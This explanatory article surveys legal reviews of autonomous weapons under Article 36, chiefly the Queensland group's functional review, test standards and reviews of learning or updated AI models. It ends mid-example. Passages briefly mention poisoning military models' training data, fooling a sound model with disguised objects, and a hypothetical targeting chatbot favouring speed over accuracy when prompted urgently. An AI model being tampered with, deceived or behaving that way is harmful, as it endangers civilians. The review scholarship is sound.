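# Legal reviews of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons: the research of the Law and the Future of War group

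## The duty to review new weapons, and the researchers who study it

In a legal review, a state determines whether using a new weapon would break international law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to carry out these reviews. Reviewers mostly apply international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. The usual way of reviewing developed around weapons that a person aims and fires, but an autonomous weapon system (AWS), once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Law and the Future of War research group at the University of Queensland in Australia has studied how states should review these systems.

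*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), traces concern about future weapons to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose parties agreed to return to the subject as science improved the armament of troops. A century later, while states were drafting the Protocol, some proposed an international body to judge new weapons. The proposal found little support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), and the Protocol instead required each state to judge its own weapons. Government experts who met before the negotiations had already noticed that technology was automating the battlefield and reducing soldiers' role in it.

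### What Article 36 asks of a state

Article 36, a single sentence, requires a state to determine whether using a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The drafters left the key terms undefined, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines the disagreements that followed.

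The duty to review applies during a weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption". On Buchan's reading, study begins as soon as a state examines a weapon or pays a company or university to research one, though a review at that point need not be detailed. Surveillance software built for the police falls under the duty once the state sees a military use for it. Development requires a closer review. Acquisition covers purchases, and a buyer cannot rely on the seller's legal opinion or another state's review, partly because the buyer may plan to use the weapon in ways its maker never considered. Adoption means entry into service, and the review at this stage can be short if the earlier ones went well.

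A weapon counts as "new" if it is new to the state, even if it is decades old. A Belgian officer quoted on an ICRC blog explained that Belgium reviews every weapon not yet in its arsenal, and any weapon it already owns if a modification alters its function. The ICRC's guide adds the case of an unmodified weapon when the state joins a new treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. How large a modification must be to trigger a new legal review is disputed, and software has made the dispute harder to resolve.

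The phrase "weapon, means or method" covers more than guns and bombs. A weapon is, broadly, an instrument for carrying out attacks. Means of warfare include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the way a force uses either of them, such as high-altitude bombing or sending out swarms of drones. The borderline cases are mostly software. Buchan treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because identifying a missile and intercepting it form an unbroken chain. Buchan also counts Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups, as a means of warfare because it informs the choice of targets, even though humans make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain is not covered. The classification matters in the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems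 but not means and methods in general.

Because of the words "in some or all circumstances", the answer is not a plain yes or no. Poison is unlawful however it is used, while a precise weapon is lawful but may not be used to attack civilians. The ICRC limits the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use", so a reviewer does not have to consider every possible crime, such as a soldier murdering a prisoner with an ordinary rifle. The reviewer does need evidence about the weapon's intended use: its intended targets, its accuracy and failure rate, the area it covers, and the wounds it inflicts.

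### The traditional review

The law prescribes no method. States that do review have nonetheless settled on roughly the same four steps, which Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set out as the traditional review:

1. The reviewer confirms that the object needs a legal review at all, and identifies its normal or expected use.
2. The reviewer looks for a rule against this particular kind of weapon, either in a treaty that binds the state or in customary law, which arises from the general practice of states when they accept it as binding. Chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind people fail here.
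3. If no such rule settles the matter, the reviewer turns to the general prohibitions. These forbid weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or contain their effects.
4. The reviewer takes account of any other considerations of law and policy.

The last step is the least clearly defined. Sanders and Copeland place the Martens clause there. The clause dates from a Hague Convention of 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. When Damian Copeland described the steps again in *A Functional Approach* (Articles of War, 2024), the fourth consisted of national policy, such as limits that a state chooses to add to its legal obligations. The difference matters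 for AWS because the ICRC treats the Martens clause as a test that a weapon can fail. Buchan thinks state practice supports using it only as an aid to interpreting other rules, but he concedes that a free-standing test would severely constrain weapons that target people autonomously.

A traditional review ends in one of three recommendations to the state: the weapon is lawful, lawful with restrictions on its use, or unlawful. Incendiary weapons are an example of the second, because international law does not ban them altogether. Using them against people violates the prohibition on unnecessary suffering, but setting fire to a structure or an empty vehicle does not. In Buchan's view, a reviewer should therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against objects. (The ICRC's study of customary law is slightly more permissive, allowing use against people when no less harmful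 weapon is feasible.) Such restrictions are supposed to appear in the rules of engagement or operating procedures that the weapon's users follow.

The traditional review largely leaves out the targeting rules, the IHL rules on attacks. There are three main ones:

- **Distinction** requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
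- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
- **Precautions** oblige an attacker to do everything feasible to minimise that harm, even when it would not be excessive.

All three depend on facts that a reviewer in an office does not have. Buchan borrows an example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland. If she fires blindly because she heard something rustle, she has probably carried out an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory, has intelligence of a planned attack from that wood and hears movement in the trees, she probably has not. Testing the rifle beforehand could not distinguish the two cases. So reviewers traditionally assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and presume that its human user will follow the targeting rules.

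This division is not strict, because the ICRC's guide includes proportionality among the rules that a reviewer should consider. It gives the example of a weapon whose destructive radius is so wide that a force could hardly use it lawfully near civilians. Even then, the reviewer attaches a condition and leaves the decision to a commander. An AWS does part of the work that a person is presumed to do, so the Queensland researchers propose an added step, the functional review.

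### Few states are known to review

The law prescribes neither a method of review nor an institution to carry it out. A standing committee, an ad hoc committee or a single defence ministry official can do the review. Buchan thinks that even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could do it in principle, though probably not for a complex AI system, because the reviewer needs to be able to consult engineers.

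The larger problem is that most states seem not to review new weapons at all. In 2006 the ICRC could name nine states with a review mechanism. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also described the procedures of nine, based on a questionnaire; its list overlaps with the ICRC's but does not include Australia. Jevglevskaja's book *International Law and Weapons Review* (2022) gives the most careful count and finds no fewer than twenty. Two of the twenty, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol. That leaves eighteen of the 174 parties at the time of writing, or about one in ten.

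Even this number rests partly on weak evidence. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities of Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, but Russia, Italy and Finland are on the list because they asserted their compliance in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Such an assertion is little evidence of what happens inside a ministry. The number could also be too low, because states tend to classify their reviews, and some may review weapons without telling anyone. Buchan's more recent article puts the number below twenty, but it takes that figure from a 2019 article, so it does not show whether more states have begun reviewing weapons since then.

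The United States is outside the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and has said expressly that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. It set up a formal review mechanism in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Israel, also outside the Protocol, calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not accepted a legal duty to conduct them. The ICRC argues that because every state is forbidden to use illegal weapons, a state that takes its obligations seriously has to find out whether a weapon is illegal before using it.

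States that have not joined the Protocol may still have a legal duty to review weapons under Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue that a state which fields a military AI capability without assessing it has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. They also argue that common Article 1 suits systems that are not obviously weapons, or that change after they enter service, better than Article 36 does, because it refers neither to "new" weapons nor to the period before use. Buchan agrees that common Article 1 requires a review, but thinks it requires only a check against IHL before the weapon enters service, whereas Article 36 requires review from the study phase, against all the international law that binds the state. The two positions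 are compatible, since common Article 1 may well cover more systems, and later changes to them, while requiring less at the beginning.

### The Queensland group

Law and the Future of War is a research group in the University of Queensland's law school. According to the university's *Law and the Future of War* page, the group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores" technological change in security, focusing on autonomous functions in military platforms, systems and weapons. Besides legal reviews, it has written about uncrewed ships, cyber operations and military medicine. Liivoja leads the group. The university's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems* describes regular dealings with Australia's defence, foreign affairs and attorney-general's departments, and trips to Geneva twice a year for the international discussions on autonomous weapons.

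The Australian Government funded the group's work through the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, according to the Lowy Institute's profile of Eve Massingham. The centre supports companies that develop autonomous systems for the military, and the group's role was to help ensure that those systems met legal and ethical standards. The funder therefore had an interest in such systems entering service. That interest is relevant when weighing the group's confidence that reviews can be made to work, though it does not count against any particular argument.

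Several of the authors have held more than one post, and their affiliations need some care:

- **Lauren Sanders** was a legal officer in the Australian Army when she and Copeland published their 2020 proposal, which they gave as their personal views. She was later a Senior Research Fellow at Queensland and a legal practitioner, according to the author note to Sanders's *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*.
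- **Damian Copeland** was never simply a Queensland academic. He did his doctoral research, on reviewing weapons enhanced by AI, at the Australian National University. The podcast episode Law and the Future of War's *Legal review of autonomous weapons* introduces him as a part-time Senior Research Fellow with the group, a serving member of the Australian Defence Force (ADF), and a director of International Weapons Review, a private legal practice that specialises in such work. In March 2024 he was a colonel and the ADF's Director of Operations and International Law.
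- **Eve Massingham** was a Senior Research Fellow in the group. With **Simon McKenzie**, who produces the podcast together with Sanders, she wrote on legal reviews of AWS and international criminal trials.
- **Tim McFarland** and **Zena Assaad** wrote a 2023 article on weapons that learn, which appears in the group's publication list, the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*.

Two frequent co-authors come from other institutions. Goussac has worked at SIPRI, and Natalia Jevglevskaja was a research fellow at the University of New South Wales in Canberra when she discussed her work in Law and the Future of War's *The Obligation to Review New Weapons*.

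Since 2024 some of the work has moved to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. The institute took over the podcast from the university after July 2024 and published the report of a third expert meeting on the subject, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025). In 2026 the group still has a page on the university's site, with Trusted Autonomous Systems among the partners, but the newest research reports listed there date from 2024, and the page has no information on whether the funding continues. Liivoja remains at Queensland as professor and deputy dean for research, and is also a director of the institute. His university publication list, which runs to October 2026, includes a new book chapter with Goussac on legal reviews as a way of governing military AI.

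## Reviewing a weapon that selects its own targets

Sanders and Copeland argue for a functional review by comparing two uses of the same heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires the gun, the reviewer applies only the four traditional steps. The soldier and the state are responsible for sparing an enemy who is surrendering or taking care around a farmhouse, and the law can hold both to account. If the army mounts the gun on an autonomous system that fires in self-defence, the reviewer must also examine several other rules in detail, including distinction and precautions, the ban on denying quarter (ordering that there be no survivors), and the protection of anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds or surrender).

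The argument starts from the traditional presumption that a weapon's human user will follow the targeting rules. An AWS performs some of that user's tasks, and the presumption doesn't apply to software, so the reviewer has to test how the system performs those tasks.

Reviewers leave the targeting rules aside out of habit, but Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a weapon would break "this Protocol", which contains those rules. Copeland concludes for this reason that the traditional method is insufficient for AWS in *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, the doctoral thesis that proposes the functional review.

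The law does not bind machines, so testing one against the targeting rules needs care. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, Massingham and McKenzie would ask whether people can use an AWS lawfully, and they warn against asking whether the system can "apply" the law. Copeland says the reviewer must find out whether the system can perform targeting functions in compliance with the targeting rules. For most purposes, the two questions call for the same evidence. The reviewer and a commander who sends out the self-defending gun both need to know how often it mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a rifleman. The difference in wording matters more for proportionality, where the dispute is about judgement rather than accuracy.

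### The eight elements of a functional review

Copeland's contribution to the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) sets out the step in practical terms. (The institute, at the US military academy at West Point, publishes Articles of War.) The reviewer examines the software, including any AI, and only those functions that the targeting rules regulate. The functional review can come before the traditional steps or, when a force adds AI to a weapon it already owns, after them. Copeland lists eight elements, given here with the machine gun as an illustration:

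1. Identify the IHL rules that govern the function. For the gun these include distinction, precautions and the protection of people who have surrendered.
2. Identify the standard of compliance, such as how reliably the system must tell an attacker from a bystander.
3. Identify the operational context. A gun guarding an empty stretch of desert has an easier task than one escorting a convoy through a town.
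4. Obtain technical, functional and performance data, such as what the sensors can detect and how the system did in trials.
5. Analyse the legal risk of the function in each context in which the force intends to use it.
6. Determine how much human control the system needs to be lawful. The reviewer might require a person to approve every shot in the town, but not in the desert.
7. Confirm which people are responsible for the system's use.
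8. Identify problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that add to the legal risk.

Copeland (2025), in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, keeps the same eight. Some of them may go further than Article 36. Article 36 does not mention lines of responsibility, and the book leaves open whether it should be interpreted as requiring a reviewer to identify them. Copeland would also let a state include its own AI policy, with its ethical commitments, in the functional review. Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring only a legal assessment, so on that reading a state could meet its treaty duty without including the policy.

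The reviewer has less to examine than the list suggests, because most of a system's parts do not perform targeting functions. Sanders and Copeland expected the first AWS to be existing weapons with added software, and mentioned the M113 armoured personnel carriers that the ADF and BAE Systems were modifying to operate with or without a crew. The reviewer can build on an earlier legal review of such a vehicle's gun. The vehicle and its radio matter only so far as they enable or restrict autonomous operation.

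For testing, Sanders and Copeland draw on an earlier article by Copeland and Luke Reynolds, *How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'* (2017). Its method starts with a review of the code, then moves to virtual tests and finally to physical ones. At each level, testers assess the individual IHL tasks in each scenario of use. If they find a weakness early, the engineers can try to fix it or, failing that, program the system to require a human decision at that point. The scenarios must match the weapon's normal or expected use. They must also vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation, because the same system may pass in one scenario and fail in another.

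### From test results to restrictions

To keep track of such mixed results, Sanders and Copeland propose an "IHL matrix", a table that lists each rule with the conditions in which the system will operate. One line might cover distinguishing a civilian object from a particular military objective. It would record the data the system needs for recognition, the light, any obscuration, the distance from sensor to object, and whether the terrain is open or complex.

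They also give the example of a drone that can identify a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres if smoke or cloud obscures the object. The table below lists those two results and adds a third row for an untested condition.

| Task | Condition | Standard met from | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish a military objective | Clear air | 300 metres | No identification from farther away |
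| Distinguish a military objective | Smoke or cloud | 30 metres | No identification from farther away |
| Distinguish a military objective | Dense urban area | No data | No autonomous identification there until tested |

The table lets a reviewer recommend the drone as "lawful with restrictions", with the restrictions taken directly from the measurements, instead of calling it "accurate" or "inaccurate" and approving or rejecting it as a whole. Engineers can use the same table earlier, as a specification of what the system must be able to do. Where the system still falls short, the state can pay for more development, restrict the task or prohibit it.

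Enforcing the restriction is the hard part. A drone may take off in clear air and fly into smoke ten minutes later. At an illustrative speed of 20 metres per second, it covers 300 metres in 15 seconds and 30 metres in a second and a half, which leaves a human supervisor almost no time to intervene. An instruction in a manual will not help much. Either the drone has to detect the smoke and change its own behaviour, in which case the smoke detector needs testing too, or the commander has to keep it away from places where smoke is likely. Sanders and Copeland acknowledge that there must be "some kind of control mechanism", but do not specify one.

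In a longer article, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2022) apply their approach to fictional case studies. These show how a reviewer would reason, but they do not test the method in practice, because whoever writes the case chooses the trial data. A real reviewer may find that the manufacturer never ran the relevant trial, or ran it on a firing range very unlike the intended battlefield.

Buchan cites that article in discussing a similar hypothetical case, an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the principle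 of distinction.

Buchan sees legal review as a "dyadic process", in which the reviewer advises the commander as well as approving or rejecting the weapon. The reviewer knows the test results, and the commander knows the situation on the battlefield. Buchan applies the idea to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people already marked as targets to their homes. It does not fire anything, but its purpose creates an obvious risk to families and neighbours. Buchan therefore thinks the reviewer should warn commanders of excessive civilian harm, require them to assess the likely harm before each attack, and stress that they must consider precautions such as waiting or using a smaller munition.

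Buchan and the Queensland authors would probably write similar restrictions for the armed vehicle. They differ in where they put the weight. Buchan still treats compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions as something that the commander usually determines, with the reviewer's help. Copeland makes the machine's own performance of those functions an object of review. Buchan's approach suits Where's Daddy?, because people decide on each strike and have time to read advice. It suits the drone in smoke less well, since the commander may learn of the changed conditions only after the attack. (Buchan does allow for this: if technical experts cannot show that a system is predictable, the reviewer may confine it to stable environments, demand direct human control throughout, or forbid its use.)

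### How well the machine must perform

All of these restrictions depend on a "required standard", which international law does not define numerically. The nearest thing to a legal test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Sanders and Copeland derive from it the requirement of a "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. They discuss the case again in the Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), which lists facts that the Tribunal considered relevant to civilian status, such as clothing, activity, age and gender.

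A system could be designed to recognise such signs. But "reasonable belief" describes a person's state of mind in particular circumstances, while a test produces error rates. To apply the standard to test results, someone has to decide what error rate is reasonable to rely on. Sanders and Copeland leave that decision to the reviewing state and discuss several ways of making it.

One possible standard is parity, meaning the machine must do as well as a person would in the same situation. Applying it requires knowing how well people do, which Sanders and Copeland think may be impossible to determine because armed conflict is so varied and uncertain. Another is a performance standard that makes no reference to people. A state may also demand more of a machine than of a soldier, as a matter of law or policy. In 2020 Sanders and Copeland described this higher standard as an ethical and policy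 choice. In 2021 they concluded that an AWS performing a distinction role must at least match the standard of reasonable belief required of a human, but called any higher standard for machines "fraught".

They also expect the standard to vary with the place, and to be higher in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited area. With the same error rates, a system will select a larger proportion of civilians where fighters are a smaller share of the population. For example, a system that recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters would select 495 fighters and 5 civilians from a group of 500 fighters and 500 civilians. In a town with 10 fighters among 1,000 people, it would select about 10 fighters and 10 civilians. This is also a reason to be wary of any single figure for accuracy. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay on the ethics of such systems,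 makes a related criticism of critics of AWS who treat reliability as a simple measure.

Each state sets its own standard, so a state in a hurry could set a low one. There is some legal pressure against this, because under the Protocol a state may have to pay compensation for violations. Sanders and Copeland point out that an international fact-finding commission could also ask how the state conducted its legal review and what it found, but they note that states have rarely used such commissions. In practice, the quality of the standard depends largely on the state's good faith.

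### Whether a machine can weigh proportionality

One of the strongest objections to AWS applies however accurate they are. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024), a submission to a parliamentary committee, argues that proportionality requires weighing human life against military advantage, and that AI cannot do this because it cannot understand the intrinsic value of a life. The Commission considers compliance "arguably impossible", however the technology develops.

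No test could refute this, because even if a machine matched the decisions of careful commanders in ten thousand scenarios, the Commission could still say that it had only imitated the weighing. Whether that matters legally depends on what the rule requires. The Protocol prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. Good performance could be enough if the rule requires only that such attacks do not happen, but not if a responsible person has to form the expectation and judge whether the harm would be excessive. Massingham and McKenzie insist that people remain responsible for the use of a weapon, which fits the second reading better but does not settle when the person has to make the judgement.

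A reviewer can accept the Commission's premise without rejecting the whole weapon, because the functional review is designed to separate one function from another. If no machine can weigh proportionality, the reviewer bars the system from doing so and leaves that decision to a person. The system could still identify armoured vehicles as targets for a human to approve. Or the reviewer could limit it to intercepting missiles over open sea, where a commander can judge before switching it on that it will put no civilians at risk.

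This reply works well for a short mission in an empty area, but it gets weaker the longer and farther the weapon operates. A commander may approve a strike zone at dawn, and a market may open there by noon. Unless the system can bring a person back into the decision, the commander's earlier judgement no longer covers what the system is doing. The Commission wants a stricter remedy, with an "informed human in the loop" to scrutinise what the system does and a ban on lethal technology that cannot work with one.

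The Commission also doubts that AWS can comply with the principle of distinction, or recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A reviewer can test these claims because they concern capability. The Commission relies partly on studies from 2018 and 2019 in which facial recognition performed worse for women and people of colour. These studies are a good reason to test for such bias, but they are too old to show what a system built now can do.

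The Commission's criticism that nothing ensures a state conducts a legal review at all is more damaging to the reply. The power to forbid a function protects civilians only if reviewers use it, and because most reviews are secret, outsiders usually cannot tell whether reviewers have done so.

The committee heard both sides, and *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of its report for the Parliament of Australia, records Liivoja's evidence that the existing rules of IHL can in principle deal with new technologies, though many may need to be reinterpreted. The subcommittee agreed that current law, particularly Article 36, is adequate. That is a political judgement about regulation, and it does not resolve the Commission's argument about the value of life.

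### What the user knew

Another worry is that an AWS might do something that looks like a war crime without anyone being guilty of it. Massingham and McKenzie (2021) address this worry in their chapter *Testing knowledge*, and their policy brief on the chapter explains what a legal review could contribute to a trial.

The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so the prosecution must prove that the accused meant the prohibited result to happen or knew that it was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. Someone who deliberately uses an AWS to attack civilians is guilty, as they would be with any other weapon, but it will be very hard to convict someone whose AWS attacks civilians unexpectedly.

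The documents from a legal review can help show what a commander knew about a weapon. For a conventional weapon, they cover matters such as its range, effects and failure rate. For an autonomous weapon system (AWS), Massingham and McKenzie would add its training data, its predictability and any evidence that it has been learning on its own. They also want armed forces to record how they distribute this information and to make those records available to investigators. Without such records, a prosecutor might be able to show that the ministry knew of a defect but not that the commander did.

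It is doubtful how far this closes the gap. Suppose a commander has read that the drone is unreliable beyond 30 metres in smoke, sends it into smoke anyway, and it kills civilians. Sanders and Copeland consider almost the same case, in which a commander knows that a system cannot recognise civilians where it is deployed, but they do not resolve it. Knowing that a weapon often fails is not the same as knowing that it is virtually certain to kill civilians this time. The review would be strong evidence of recklessness, which the Court's statute does not generally punish. It could also help the defence by showing that the commander stayed within the approved limits. Liivoja told the Australian committee that where no individual has the required intent, the state that chose to use the system is still responsible. State responsibility may lead to compensation, but not to anyone's prosecution.

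### Three stages over a weapon's life

A reviewer who first sees an AWS shortly before purchase can do little except approve, restrict or reject it, because the designers have already chosen the sensors and the training data. Copeland therefore spreads the legal review over the weapon's life, in three stages.

In the **informative stage**, lawyers tell the system's designers and developers what the state's legal obligations are. For the self-defending machine gun, they might explain, while there is still time to add a sensor, that the gun must be able to recognise surrender. Copeland's book includes an early self-assessment in this stage. The **determinative stage** comes before use in armed conflict and contains the traditional steps. The reviewer uses test results to help decide whether the weapon is lawful and on what conditions. In the **governance stage**, the state monitors whether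 the weapon remains lawful in service. The book's headings for this stage include certification for particular environments and operations, a repeat of the functional review, and the relationship with Article 82 of the Protocol, which requires legal advisers to be available to commanders.

A lawyer who is involved early and spends years advising the designers may find it awkward to tell them at the end that the weapon fails the legal review. A separate reviewer for the determinative stage would reduce that problem, but a small defence ministry may have only a few lawyers who understand the system well enough to do either job.

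## Machine learning, software updates and when to review again

The software in a weapon can stay as the reviewer approved it, change when engineers update it, or change as the weapon continues to learn in use. Each case gives the reviewer a different problem.

To build a drone that recognises tanks, its makers train a model on labelled images. Training determines the model's numerical weights, which control how it classifies a new image. If the makers freeze those weights before the drone enters service, the model is fixed. If engineers later retrain the model or adjust a setting, they produce an update, which they can test before release and withdraw if it goes wrong. With in situ learning, the drone changes its own weights during operations and may act on the new ones before anyone has tested them.

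An AI-enabled weapon may need another review even if its model has not changed. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians because they misread a pattern on the region's traditional clothing. The testers had included such clothing, but the error occurs only when the drone's camera captures the pattern from a particular angle. Several platoons report the same mistake, although the drones have not changed since approval. Kwik wants militaries to feed such reports back into the review, as best practice rather than a binding duty. The first deaths may have been a true accident, but it would be much harder to excuse the same mistake a month later.

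### What testing can supply

Goussac and Liivoja, writing for Articles of War in 2025, list four features of military AI that complicate legal reviews: its range of uses, its doubtful reliability, its iterative development and the role of industry.

Armed forces use AI for surveillance, logistics and electronic warfare as well as in weapons, and some of these uses involve rules that a weapons reviewer rarely handles, such as space law or the law of the sea. An update can also change a system's use. For example, an army might buy software to map roads, and a later release might add vehicle recognition for targeting. The army may never have reviewed the original, because mapping software did not need a legal review.

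With iterative development, makers keep changing the product after they sell it. Buying such a system is more like buying a service than buying a shell or a rifle, so a single review at purchase suits it poorly. The makers also hold much of the performance data. Trade secrets, contracts, classification and fear of liability can all keep that data from the reviewer, as Goussac and Liivoja noted when they returned to the subject in July 2026. A state that wants to check each release therefore needs a contractual right to the test results. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barristers' post addressed to manufacturers, recommends that every update come with a change log and its own test evidence. The chambers has a commercial interest in offering such advice, but a reviewer who can see exactly what changed will finish sooner.

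Goussac and Liivoja's 2026 article distinguishes three reliability problems. A model can be opaque, so that nobody can inspect how it reaches its answers. It can be brittle, performing worse when conditions differ from those in its training data. An enemy can also tamper with the training data so that the model misclassifies certain targets, without the fault showing up in tests under normal conditions. Buchan adds that an enemy can deceive a sound model without tampering with it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software identifies it as a military transport.

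The Queensland group held a workshop in 2024 on assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system will behave as it should. Sanders, Sam Hartridge and Liivoja wrote the report, *Assurance for military systems incorporating Artificial Intelligence*. The confidence a test can justify depends partly on the number of trials. If a drone makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

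Buchan worries that without a technical explanation, good test results may be "more luck than judgement". This slightly overstates the problem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, with good evidence that it worked. A large, realistic trial also provides evidence about an opaque weapon. But an explanation would help the reviewer judge how the weapon would perform in untested conditions, which are common on a battlefield.

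Those conditions include the people who use a system. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers under pressure type urgent-sounding requests to a chatbot that helps to analyse targets. The urgent wording leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, and many of the targets the officers approve turn out to be civilians. Tests by calm engineers would not reveal this problem, and even a simulated emergency might not, because the testers know it is a simulation.

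### A weapon that learns in use

McFarland and Assaad's 2023 article is about in situ learning. Their example is a weapon whose task is to locate and shoot targets. It may learn that it hits moving targets more often if it aims slightly ahead of them, by an amount that depends on their distance and speed. McFarland and Assaad call this optimisation, because the weapon's goal stays the same while its method improves.

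On a plain reading of Article 36, the state must finish its review before it deploys the weapon. The reviewer would have to anticipate everything the weapon might encounter and how each encounter might change its behaviour, then judge whether each resulting behaviour would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. There are too many combinations to test them all, and a capable enemy will do things that nobody predicted.

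Many writers have therefore proposed that a state approve the weapon in its initial condition and then review it periodically after deployment. McFarland and Assaad find some support for this in existing practice, because states that conduct reviews generally treat a weapon as new if someone has modified it in a legally significant way. Those states were presumably thinking of changes made by people, but McFarland and Assaad see no obstacle to counting changes that the weapon makes to itself.

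Article 36 is meant to prevent the use of unlawful weapons, but if a weapon is reviewed only after it has learned a new behaviour, it may already have been used with that behaviour unreviewed. McFarland and Assaad propose that every review cover the period ahead. The reviewer assesses the weapon's present behaviour and all the behaviour it could reasonably learn before the next review. If all of that is lawful, the weapon can stay in service until then, and the series of reviews as a whole satisfies Article 36.

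This requires limits on learning. Engineers might add separate software that confines the weapon to permitted behaviours, or that makes it stop and request an operator's input when something goes wrong. The state can also review the weapon more often. If a gun may shift its aim by no more than, say, two degrees before the next review, the reviewer can test that range, but there is very little basis for a test if the gun may change how it recognises targets.

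McFarland and Assaad then use risk to decide when learning calls for an additional review. Optimisation that does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour can proceed without one. If learning increases the risk to civilians or creates a different kind of risk, the weapon needs another review, because a person has to decide whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions. So the locate-and-shoot weapon must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than envisaged in its first review, even if it would destroy more targets that way.

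This line is sensible but hard to build into a machine. Engineers can set limits on what the weapon measures, but those limits don't fully control the risk. Even aiming ahead of a moving target changes where the misses land. A round that used to hit the road behind a truck may now hit the road in front of it, where there is an oncoming bus. And a minimum distance from civilians protects only the civilians the weapon detects.

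The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, takes a much more cautious view of in situ learning. If machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, the user may be unable to predict or explain what it does. The ICRC considers that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature and wants a treaty to prohibit weapons of this kind. But its objection concerns unpredictability, so it might not apply to a weapon that can learn only within a narrow, tested range. The same paper calls for a new review when machine learning affects how an AWS selects or engages targets, which would make little sense if every weapon that learns were already unlawful.

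### Many units that learn separately

McFarland and Assaad also raise a practical problem that may be worse than the legal one. If every drone learns from its own experience, a force that bought one type will soon own hundreds of slightly different weapons. Reviewing 500 drones once a month, at one working day per drone, would occupy about 24 people full time. All of them would need to understand the software, and some would be working in a combat zone.

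Spot checks would help less than they do for ammunition, because a drone that has learned something dangerous may not be in the sample. McFarland and Assaad mention research into systems that report their own changes to alert the user that a new review may be necessary, but they regard this as only part of a solution. A drone can report that its weights have changed, but it may not be able to determine whether the change matters legally.

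If all the drones have the same fixed limits, a reviewer can examine those limits once instead of examining what each drone has learned, provided that the limits do contain the learning. Alternatively, the force can forbid learning in the field, collect the data from all the drones, retrain one model centrally and send the same tested version to every unit. This replaces in situ learning with an ordinary update. The drones can no longer adapt on the spot, and an error in the new version reaches all of them at once, as in Kwik's case of the misread clothing, but one platoon's report can lead to a correction for everyone. For most weapons, central retraining seems the better choice, at least while reviewers are scarce.

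### Which updates need a new review

In an invented example, a manufacturer tests a drone before and after an update, using 1,000 tanks and 1,000 tractors each time. The update raises the drone's correct identification of tanks from 90% to 96%, but also raises the share of tractors mistaken for tanks from 1% to 3%. The army then plans to use the drone over farmland with 50 tanks and 1,000 tractors.

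| Place and version | Tanks identified | Tractors mistaken for tanks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, old version | 900 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 94.5% |
| Test, update | 960 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 96.5% |
| Farmland, old version | 45 of 50 | 10 of 1,000 | 98.6% |
| Farmland, update | 48 of 50 | 30 of 1,000 | 97.0% |

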